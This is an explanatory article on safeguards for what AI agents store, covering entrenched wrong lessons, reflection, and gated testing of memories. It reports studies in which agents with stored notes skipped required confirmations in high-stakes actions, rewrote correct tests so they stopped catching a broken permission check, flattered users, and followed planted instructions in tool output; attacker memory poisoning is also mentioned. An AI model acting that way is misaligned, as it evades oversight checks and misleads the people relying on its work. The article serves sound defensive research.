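# Safeguards for what AI agents store: checks before writing, evidence records, expiry and re-testing of memories and skills

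## How a wrong lesson gets stored and stays

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a shell or a company's software. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change between tasks, so an agent must store what it learns elsewhere if it is to improve with use. It usually does this in memory, which is text that the agent saves in one task and reads in later ones. Some memories are facts, such as the address of a test server. Others are lessons, which are drawn from past runs and tell the agent how to act in future. An agent may also keep skills, which are reusable procedures written as code or instructions, sometimes with supporting files.

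*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, in which agents with active memory completed over 80% of tasks and agents with only a long context completed roughly 45%. But the survey also describes memory as a loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it writes, and what it has written shapes its later decisions. One bad write can therefore pollute the store for many steps. Proposed safeguards range from tests before storage to expiry dates, and they are easier to judge after tracing how a single bad lesson affects an agent over time.

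### One bad lesson, once around

Suppose a company's deployment agent uploads new versions of a program to a server. One day the agent runs the upload command and gets a connection error. The cause is a network fault that will clear within a minute, but the error message doesn't show that. The agent reads the command's help text, finds the option `--legacy`, and tries again with it. By then the network is back, and the upload succeeds. At the end of the task, the agent records the lesson "uploads need the --legacy flag".

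The next week the agent gets another upload job, searches its memory for anything similar and finds the lesson. It adds the flag from the start, and the upload succeeds, as it would have without the flag.

This completes the cycle of acting, observing, writing, retrieving and acting again. The second run shows no sign of failure and may even seem to confirm the lesson. Because the agent now always adds the flag, it never sees an upload work without it, which is the one observation that would refute the lesson. The result is an entrenched error, a mistaken memory or skill that stays in use and that ordinary use does not correct.

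### What sets off a write

The deployment agent wrote its lesson unasked, at the end of a task. Memories also come about in other ways, and these differ in who or what decides the content. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguished four of them while studying how attackers plant text in agents' memories. (The `--legacy` error needs no attacker.)

With an explicit command, a user types "remember that uploads need --legacy" and the agent stores that claim without evaluating it. A standing policy in the system prompt, the operator's permanent instructions to the model, asks the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, so the model decides what to keep. Compression happens when a session ends or when a long history no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent then summarises the history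 and keeps the summary. An agent can also turn a finished task into a skill, as the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager did with code in 2023. This is triggered by what happened during the run, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error. For example, the deployment agent might save an upload script that includes `--legacy`.

When someone explicitly tells an agent to store something, the content comes from outside the model. In other cases the model infers what is worth keeping, and Dash and colleagues found that agent systems typically have no check between that decision and the permanent store. They rate skills as the higher-impact target because a stored procedure directly controls execution rather than only informing the agent's reasoning.

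Compression also loses information. Du gives the example of a day-one instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive the first summary but be gone by the third.

### Three ways an entry goes bad

"Uploads need the --legacy flag" can be a bad memory for different reasons. In the story above, it was wrong when the agent wrote it. It could also be too broad. If the agent learned the lesson on one old storage server that does reject uploads without the flag, the memory should name that server. Or it could be out of date, because every server needed the flag until an upgrade in March. The stored sentence is the same in all three cases, so no one can tell which case applies by rereading it.

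A lesson can be wrong when it is first stored. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a booking task whose rules prohibit paying for reservation changes with travel certificates. When the system rejects such a payment, the agent may mistakenly blame the order of its steps and store advice to retry the prohibited payment with the steps reordered.

The closest measured parallel to the `--legacy` error is in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). The experiment used 256 invented routine jobs, such as sending invoices, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, the agent picked the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a new session of the same model, given the lesson and the log, chose a tool for the next run. The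 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson, averaged over 11 current models, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant memory replaced it.

Models varied widely around this average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading such a lesson, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39.1% of cases. Most of the effect came from jobs whose log did not state that failures were independent, where some suspicion of a tool that has just failed is not plainly irrational. Still, the lesson contained no observation that was not already in the log. The models in this experiment could check the lesson against hundreds of recorded runs, whereas the deployment agent has only one failure and one success to go on. A model without the log seems likely to go wrong more often, but Nakayashiki did not test this.

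An agent can make a correct lesson too broad when it writes the lesson down or when it later reads it. One of the Qwen lessons advised switching to the other backup tool within the same run if the first tool failed, but the later session applied this to its first choice in a new run. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between writing and reading errors precise. Suppose an action is right only in some context c₀. If the note omits that condition, an agent that follows the note exactly acts wrongly in every other context, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a new task lies outside c₀. If the note includes the condition but the agent acts on the note in another context, the agent has made a reading error.

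In the experiments, users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. "Go ahead, no need to check with me" was stored as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". On a five-level scale of scope, 93% of 599 such notes were broader than the instruction behind them. With its notes loaded, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then skipped the required check in 66–81% of simulated high-stakes episodes, compared with under 1% without memory. Raw transcripts of the same chores, which cannot overstate what the user said, still raised the rate to between 10% and 60% for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how much harm followed, which makes harmful notes hard to catch by reading them.

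In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) added lessons to an agent's memory one at a time and compared its scores with and without each lesson. The test tasks included similar tasks where the lesson should help, look-alike tasks where it should not apply, and tasks the agent had already solved. Lessons often raised scores on the similar tasks and lowered them on the look-alikes. Broad, unconditional lessons did the most harm, both on look-alikes and on previously solved tasks. Narrowing the conditions afterwards repaired some of these lessons, so the harmful lessons often contained a valid rule.

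A lesson can also be stored with the conditions under which it applies and lose them later. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 abstract puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had the model rewrite its lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solutions. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When the model processed the whole set in one update, its score stayed at 100%, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop, not the experience itself. One mechanism they identified is that rewriting removes a lesson's conditions. Newer models also got worse after an initial gain. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, and an agent running on it with full control over its own memory peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, but stayed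 above the 40% it scored without memory.

A stale entry causes harm when a search returns it without its replacement. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memories distort agents' answers, the memory system LightMem retrieved only the outdated entry in about 71% of the relevant cases, and accuracy in those cases was about 12%.

### How closely agents follow what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents follow their memories closely rather than treating them as weak hints, which is why a wrong memory matters. The study tested an agent that writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one that plans short driving trajectories, and one that classifies network attacks. Each agent stored past tasks with its own outputs and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. When a new task closely resembled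 a retrieved one, the new output closely resembled the old output. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but it also leads the agent to repeat old mistakes.

They then varied what the agents could store.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records (accuracy, %) | Driving (success, %) | Network attacks (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
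| Every run | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Runs that passed a coarse automatic check | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Runs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing every run was worse than adding nothing to memory, clearly so for two of the three agents. With the coarse check, which relied on a language model's judgement, the health-records agent no longer did worse than with its fixed starting set, but the driving agent still did. To test whether stored errors were the cause, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored trajectories with correct ones. Under the first two adding policies in the table (every run, and the coarse check), the original agent fell further behind this error-free version as runs accumulated, because it retrieved stored errors as examples and made further errors.

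Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, though the pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A bigger reservation is that the memories were records of whole past runs, not lessons. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents reliably depend on raw records but often overlook or misinterpret condensed ones. That finding gives some reason to hope that the deployment agent would ignore its bad lesson.

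An agent probably would not ignore a wrong lesson as specific as "uploads need the --legacy flag". In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents short pieces of written advice that were plausible but wrong for the task. Five models followed the advice at the first step in 63–72% of cases, and they recovered poorly afterwards. On the tasks where it complied, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 23.5% of the time, against 49.0% on the same tasks without the advice. The smallest Gemma model lost only about two points, mainly because its success rate was already low without the advice. These rates don't represent everyday use, since the researchers wrote the advice to mislead and chose tasks whose outcome memory could change. The results are compatible with *Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, which found that agents neglect condensed lessons partly because the lessons are vague.

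### Why ordinary use does not correct the error

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trap as the `--legacy` story. An agent meets repeated timeouts from an online service and stores "API X failed". It then becomes less likely to try the service again, so it misses observations that could contradict the entry. The paper traces the problem to the moment of writing, when the agent keeps the most probable explanation and discards the others, such as a temporary limit on requests. Overwriting the entry with "API X is operational" does not solve this, because the next temporary timeout reverses the change.

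Deleting the lesson may not be enough either. If someone removes the `--legacy` entry after fifty uploads, the logs of those uploads remain, all successful and all with the flag. An agent that draws lessons from these logs may well arrive at the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their direct evidence for it is only a correlation between earlier rules and later ones. They also compared agents that stored guidance derived from past runs with agents that discarded it after each task. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings. The gap was largest for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks (54.7% success when discarding, 26.7% when storing) and smallest for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks (96.0% against 92.7%). These results suggest that an unchecked lesson can do more harm than good, though they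 do not prove that error reproduction was the cause.

The proposed safeguards catch different errors. Confirming a lesson outside the agent before storing it, here with a single upload without the flag, catches lessons that are wrong when written. Trying the lesson on tasks that look similar catches those that are too broad. Where no simple test exists, independent approval by another model or review by a person can catch both kinds. Expiry dates and confidence decay (lowering an entry's weight as time passes without fresh confirmation) address stale entries, and re-testing does the same for stored skills. A record of source and evidence doesn't catch errors by itself, but it lets an operator find and withdraw entries whose supporting reasons no longer hold, whether those entries were wrong from the start, too broad or stale.

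## What evidence a lesson needs

The lesson "uploads need the --legacy flag" rested on one failure and one success, both events outside the model, and on the model's own explanation of the difference between them. Many agents learn this way, through a practice called reflection. After a task, the model reviews its run, decides what went wrong and saves the conclusion. Experiments since 2023 suggest that reflection helps mainly when something other than the model's opinion determines whether the run succeeded.

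### Reflection with a test attached

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known early design. An actor, a language model with tools, attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often just as pass or fail. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, then writes a short text about what to do differently. The actor restarts the task with that text in its memory, and the loop repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the tries run out. Memory holds only one to three reflections, and they serve retries of one task, so a mistaken reflection has little time to do damage.

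On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programs, GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the problems alone and 91.0% with Reflexion. The evaluator was up to six unit tests, small checks that run the program on sample inputs. The model wrote the tests, but a real interpreter ran them.

Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the loop and tested the agent on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no written reflection, the agent solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, fewer than GPT-4 alone, because it could not tell when a program already worked and kept making harmful edits. Each gap is only four problems, so its exact size means little.

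Faulty tests also did harm. On MBPP, another Python benchmark, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed all their self-written tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and the loop submitted them as finished. The opposite error was more frequent. When the self-written tests failed on MBPP, the program was correct 59% of the time, and a reflection on such a false failure would explain a bug that did not exist. Shinn and colleagues considered this the lesser problem because the agent may spot the bad test and keep its code. That is reasonable when the agent is retrying one task, but less so if it keeps the reflection for later tasks.

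### With the correct answers and without them

In Reflexion's experiments on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each attempt with the correct answer. An agent in deployment does not have the correct answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gain remains without it in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on samples of 100 to 200 questions.

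| GPT-4, accuracy in % | GSM8K (school mathematics) | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Revised, stopping once the answer was correct | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| Revised twice, with no correct answers available | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

In the middle row, the correct answers were used only to stop the model from revising an answer that was already right. A loop with that protection cannot lower the score. Without it, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, and it often replaced correct answers with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round. Huang and colleagues attributed the drop to wrong options that look relevant once a prompt casts doubt on the first choice.

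Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found that models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, and that the main difficulty was producing that feedback. Self-correction worked with a reliable outside source of feedback, such as a code interpreter, or when developers had trained the model for it on a large dataset, often of more than 100,000 examples. Prompting alone worked only on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as combining four numbers to make 24. They discounted several reported successes because the experimenters had used the correct answers, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, or had prompted the model poorly for its first attempt.

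### What newer models have changed

These results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to notice and repair mistakes as they reason, and the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models a second pass with no outside feedback. Pooled across models, scores rose on every benchmark. The gain was largest on satisfiability puzzles, where the model must find values that make a logical formula true, a task in which answers are hard to find but easy to check. On these puzzles, the second pass removed about 66% of the errors and turned at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong.

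Gains and losses were closer to equal on tasks where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.56% of its answers and made 9.32% wrong.

Better models also have less to gain from revising, for a reason that Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, put into a formula. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is then

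(1 − A) × R − A × H.

Llama-3.1-70B started at about 89% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points because the model had far more correct answers than wrong ones. If a model starts at 95% and corrects the same share of its errors, revision raises accuracy only if it spoils less than about 1.8% of the correct answers. Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal inference. Many of these models are small or old, and neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

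These experiments all concern answers, not stored lessons, but they are relevant because an agent has to judge whether a run went well before it can say what the run teaches. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly with an agent that writes database queries and grades its own past work. The agent answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memories, and 56.9% when a separate signal, which did not use the correct answers, lowered the grades of memories that looked overrated. Self-grading alone therefore helped here, but it produced less than half the improvement seen with the separate signal added. The separate signal helps only if it tends to be wrong in different cases from the agent, a condition that is also hard to meet when one model both writes and approves a lesson.

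Outside feedback can improve an agent's lessons even when it doesn't include correct answers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) built an agent's lessons from what happened when its code ran in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. This raised accuracy by up to 17.1 points without an answer key. Another option is to use correct answers only in training. *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) had a model compare failed runs with reference solutions, then trained a smaller model on the resulting reflections. The smaller model reflected on new runs without a reference and did better than Reflexion-style prompting on three planning and customer-service benchmarks. This fits the training condition in the survey by Kamoi and colleagues.

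### Real feedback can mislead as well

An agent can learn the wrong lessons even when it is correctly told whether each run succeeded. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a web-browsing agent this feedback after every task and used ReasoningBank, a published memory system, to draw lessons from both successes and failures. With the benchmark's tasks in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, memory raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When the tasks were shuffled, the success rate was 4.5 points lower with memory than without it.

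Some of the stored lessons show why a verdict is not enough. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was occasionally close enough to pass. The agent stored the trick, and the earlier it did so, the more often it used it in later tasks. In another task, a user who grinds their teeth asked a shopping site for "something that could alleviate" it. The agent recommended seeing a dentist and failed, because the benchmark's correct answer was a mouth guard. The agent's lesson was to gather details about the patient before giving medical guidance. The verdict was correct but didn't include the cause of the failure. Adding the scoring criteria, the website's error messages and clearer instructions to the lesson-writing step recovered 31% of the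 loss.

Nakayashiki's experiment, *Lessons from Luck*, isolates the role of chance. After the better of two tools failed by chance, a lesson from that run led models to choose the worse tool next time in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant memory. Before the main run, which produced 90,084 valid answers, Nakayashiki fixed the 256 jobs, the prompts and the analysis, and deposited them publicly with a timestamp. Fixing the analysis beforehand matters because someone who chooses the comparison after seeing the data can easily find an effect of this size by accident.

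When the lesson was written after the same tool had succeeded, the rate was only 0.4%. It was also low, at 0.2%, when the lesson was written after the failure but the new session was told that the previous run had succeeded. The harm therefore came from the lesson and the reported failure together. No condition reported the failure without advice, so how much the advice contributed is unclear.

The lesson's effect was 4.2 points in the half of the jobs where failures were logged as independent, and 18.1 points in the other half.

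Lucky successes did not have the same effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant memory. The haversine trick was also a lucky success, but it persisted. One plausible reason is that Nakayashiki's models had a log showing that the lucky tool was worse, while the browsing agent had no such record.

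The way systems ask for lessons may be partly at fault. The experiment used slightly modified versions of ReasoningBank's instructions. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives. One added a note asking the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand. The other used the same instruction after both successes and failures, and allowed the model to answer that nothing needed to change. The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after a chance failure, for the six models with a clear effect and for all 11 on average.

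| Model | Standard instruction (%) | Single instruction (%) | With the added note (%) | Irrelevant memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 6.6 | 33.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

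Changing an instruction is very easy, so this is an attractive first step, though it did little for Mistral Large 4. However, every failure in the experiment was temporary, so an instruction that made models ignore all failures would have scored perfectly. Nakayashiki did not test whether the new instructions also keep an agent from drawing the lesson it should when a tool really has broken.

A lesson's wording did not reliably predict its effect. Claude Opus 5.5 named the worse tool in 67% of its lessons and never chose it. One of those lessons included the statement "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok 4.7 never named the worse tool in its lessons, yet chose it 10.5% of the time after reading them.

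### What one failure is worth

Suppose 5% of tools are broken, a broken tool fails half the time, and a sound one fails 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 tools, 50 are broken, and 25 of those fail on the next run. The other 950 are sound, and 95 of them fail. That makes 120 failures, 25 of them from broken tools, so an agent that sees a tool fail once should put the probability that it is broken at 25/120, or about 21%.

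The failure makes it four times as likely that the tool is broken, but an agent that stores "this tool is broken" after every first failure will be wrong in 95 cases out of 120. Switching tools may not make sense either. The tool now has about an 18% chance of failing on its next run (0.21 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.1), which is better than an alternative that fails 40% of the time.

A second failure raises the probability that the tool is broken to about 57%, and a third to 87%. If three successes follow the first failure, the probability drops to about 4%, slightly below its starting value. These figures assume that the runs are independent. Three failed uploads during the same one-minute network fault are little more evidence than one.

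### Ranking the evidence

The model's own assessment of its run is the weakest evidence for a lesson. It can be quite good when the model can check the answer step by step, as in the satisfiability puzzles, but it is poor when a wrong answer looks much like a right one. A failed test that the model wrote itself is only slightly stronger evidence, because such tests were often wrong on MBPP.

A single result from a reliable verifier (whatever judges whether the task succeeded) is stronger evidence than the model's self-assessment because the model did not produce it. One result is enough to record an event, such as an upload failing on a certain day with a certain error, but not a general rule, because the result could be due to chance.

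Repeated outcomes are stronger evidence than a single outcome because they make luck a less likely explanation, provided that the runs are independent and the agent has sometimes acted differently. Fifty successful uploads with `--legacy` do not support the lesson that uploads need the flag, because the agent never left it out.

The strongest evidence is a controlled comparison, in which the agent runs the same task under the same conditions with and without the lesson's recommended change. The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Testing "Tool A is more reliable than tool B" may take dozens of runs of each, because both sometimes fail. "Uploads need the --legacy flag" is much easier to test, because one successful upload without the flag refutes it. A failed upload without the flag would be less conclusive, because the network might have gone down again.

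## Testing a lesson before it is stored

An operator can require a controlled comparison for every lesson an agent proposes before the agent may store it. This is one kind of write gate, a check that a proposed memory or skill must pass before it is stored. A gate can let in an entry that is wrong, too broad or harmful (a false acceptance), or keep out one that would have helped (a false rejection).

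One of the strictest checks is Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, which Tang and colleagues built after finding that lessons often help on similar tasks but do harm on tasks that only look similar. It treats each lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases that refute it. This takes dozens of trial runs per lesson, so the method suits work that a program can check with little compute.

### Writing the lesson so that it can fail

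The lesson "Uploads need the --legacy flag" is hard to test because it doesn't say which uploads it covers or what should happen when the agent follows it. In Tang and colleagues' method, a model turns the record of a finished task into a hypothesis with four fields. The table shows their flight-booking example beside a version of the upload lesson.

| Field | Flight booking | Upload |
|---|---|---|
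| Precondition | The task asks for a round trip and gives the origin, destination and dates | The task uploads a program to a company server |
| Behaviour change | Select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching | Add `--legacy` to the first upload command |
| Expected effect | The search contains both dates and the round-trip setting | The upload finishes without a connection error |
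| Verifier | A check of the booking database | A script that compares the file on the server with the original |

A fixed rule or a small language model scores, from 0 to 1, how well a situation matches the lesson's precondition. The lesson takes effect if the score is 0.5 or higher.

### Three sets of test cases

The gate loads the lesson temporarily and leaves the permanent memory unchanged. The agent attempts each test case with and without the lesson, and the verifier gives both attempts a score between 0 and 1. The effect of the lesson on case x is

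Δ(x) = score with the lesson − score without it.

By default, the gate uses eight target cases, on which the lesson should improve the agent's results. These cases meet the lesson's precondition but differ from the original task in wording, details or tools, so a lesson that fits only the original task won't improve the results.

Another 16 cases are look-alikes, which resemble the original task but call for different behaviour or lie at the edge of the precondition. Zhang and colleagues, who studied what happens when models keep rewriting their lessons, found an example of why look-alikes are needed. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, an agent had stored the advice that tasks that change a substance's state may require a lighter, fire source or oven. A task to freeze water would expose the problem, because freezing requires cooling.

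The last 16 cases check that the lesson doesn't break tasks the agent already solves. The gate draws its cases from an archive of these solved tasks, from variations on the original task and from tasks that a model invents. It discards any case that the verifier cannot score consistently.

The formulas for choosing look-alikes favour cases outside the stated precondition, so if the precondition is very broad, its counterexamples can be counted as target cases. For example, "in state-change tasks" covers freezing as well as boiling. A freezing task might then count as a target case, and averaging the results could hide its failure. The gate might still catch the problem, because some look-alikes are similar tasks that the agent has already solved, whether or not they meet the precondition.

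### Store, narrow or reject

From the scores, the gate calculates three numbers:

- G, the gain, is the average of Δ(x) over the target cases.
- F, the failure rate, is the share of look-alikes where the score drops or the expected effect is missing.
- D, the damage, is the average drop in score over the solved tasks, with improvements counted as zero.

It stores the lesson if G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01.

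If the verifier reports only pass or fail and the agent runs each case once, these limits require a lesson to produce at least one net success on the eight target cases and no failures on the 16 look-alikes or the 16 tasks the agent already solved. One extra success on the target cases is a gain of 12.5%, which is enough. One failure in either group of 16 is 6.25%, which is too many.

Under a literal reading of F's definition, a correct one-way booking would fail, because the flight lesson's expected effect includes a return date. Anyone building such a gate should specify the right result for each look-alike separately.

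If a lesson has enough gain but too many failures, the gate tries once to repair it by finding a narrower precondition that keeps the successful cases and excludes the failing ones. It goes ahead with the repair only if the share of successful cases lost plus the share of failing cases still included is small.

Tang and colleagues describe a calendar lesson that had the agent edit the existing event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It gained 10.4% on target cases but failed three of 16 look-alikes, such as requests for a second event. The separation score was 0.07, so the gate limited the lesson to cases where exactly one matching event exists and the user explicitly wants its time changed. The narrower lesson gained 7.6% and failed none of the look-alikes, and the gate stored it. The gate rebuilds the test cases after narrowing a lesson, because a condition fitted to known failures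 will tend to pass those cases.

Another lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. It helped on several target cases but failed five of 16 look-alike cases, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. No narrower condition separated good cases from bad ones well enough (the score was 0.31), so the gate rejected the lesson.

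### The upload lesson at the gate

In the original story, the flag made no difference. The agent runs eight target uploads with the flag and the same eight without it, and all 16 succeed. The gain is zero, so the gate rejects the lesson.

The lesson can still pass by chance. If the network drops during one of the uploads without the flag, the test will show a 12.5% gain even if the flag has no effect. The other cases won't catch the mistake, because a flag with no effect won't make them fail. Repeating every case in which the two results differ would probably show that the gain was accidental.

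Suppose one old storage server really does need the flag and newer servers reject uploads that use it. The lesson then helps only on the old server, and the gate can use the server's name to narrow the precondition to that server and test again. But if the newer servers ignore the flag, the broad version does no damage in the test and the gate stores it. The gate measures a lesson's effect on the agent's results, so a false lesson can pass while it is harmless and cause trouble later, for example when a new release removes the flag.

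If every server needs the flag until an upgrade in March, the lesson will pass the gate in February, and the gate won't detect that the upgrade has made the lesson outdated. The operator also needs copies of the servers for testing, because dozens of trial uploads to live servers could do more harm than the lesson.

### Accurate lessons can still do harm

A lesson can be true where the agent learned it and still do harm elsewhere. Liang and colleagues showed this with agents that repaired small Python projects. In each project, the code was correct and read-only, but a test expected the code's former behaviour, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents often saved notes such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

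After ten such repairs, the agents faced 50 projects with the reverse situation, in which the failing test was right and the read-only code contained a broken safeguard. In one project, for example, a permission check gave administrator rights to an unknown role. In each project, the agent should have left the test failing and reported the problem. The table shows how often it instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect.

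| Model | No memory (%) | Transcripts of the ten repairs (%) | The agent's own notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

In most of these cases, the agent rewrote the test to expect the faulty output. For the permission check, the rewritten test usually asserted that an unknown role may delete things. If someone later repaired the check, that test would fail, making the correct fix look like an error.

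Checking whether the notes were true would not have prevented this, because the code was frozen and the earlier tests were out of date. Trying the lesson on eight more outdated tests would not have helped either. The gate needs a case in which the code is wrong and the test is right. The agent's ten successful repairs include no such case, so a person or a model has to come up with one.

The choice of verifier matters just as much. If the verifier for a lesson about failing tests only checks whether they now pass, an agent can satisfy it by rewriting a correct test. Liang and colleagues instead ran the final test against the broken code in a clean directory and checked whether it still detected the defect. A gate likewise needs a verifier whose result the lesson cannot change.

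Reading an agent's notes is a poor substitute for running the agent with them. In experiments where users had told agents to stop asking for confirmation, notes that a rater judged fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of episodes, compared with 86.0% for the broadest notes.

Preferences can spread in the same way. Some users asked for kindness after a painful event, such as a failed exam, and the agents noted this. With these notes, all five Claude models were 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem to a better one.

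Liang and colleagues chose tasks outside the scope of each memory, so these rates don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. They also didn't test a write gate. Their results show why a gate should include look-alikes, but not whether 16 would be enough.

### What the tests changed

In one run, Tang and colleagues' gate stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 improved the target cases by more than the required amount, so a gate that tested only those cases would have stored them too. Tang and colleagues' gate rejected them. They failed 22.8% of their look-alikes on average, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons.

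The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the gate one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent's model. A stored lesson counted as harmful if it made results worse on tasks held back from the gate. The web tasks come from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and the app tasks come from AppWorld.

| Version of the gate | Harmful lessons among those stored (%) | Web tasks solved (%) | App tasks completed (%) |
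|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.6 | 39.8 | 78.8 |
| Without look-alikes | 10.6 | 37.4 | 75.8 |
| Without solved tasks | 8.1 | 38.2 | 76.9 |
| Without target cases | 8.2 | 36.8 | 74.9 |
| Without narrowing | 4.4 | 37.1 | 75.4 |
| Free text instead of four fields | 11.3 | 35.6 | 72.9 |
| A model's judgement instead of executable checks | 9.4 | 36.7 | 74.1 |

Removing the look-alikes roughly tripled the share of harmful lessons. That increase may overstate how much the look-alikes contribute, because the paper's appendix says this version stored every lesson that improved the original task, which would mean the other tests were removed too. Writing lessons as free text did slightly more harm, presumably because a lesson without a precondition is hard to limit to the situations it fits. Replacing the executable checks with a model's opinion lowered performance by 3.1 points on web tasks and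 4.7 on app tasks, an early sign of the problems with letting a model decide which lessons to store.

The best settings needed about 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate. Running the default 40 cases with and without the lesson would take 80 agent runs, unless the operator reuses earlier results for the runs without it. The agent may propose up to three lessons after a single task, so testing them can easily take more work than the task itself. Targeted selection of cases saves some of this work. With eight cases, it exposed about twice as many bad lessons as random selection.

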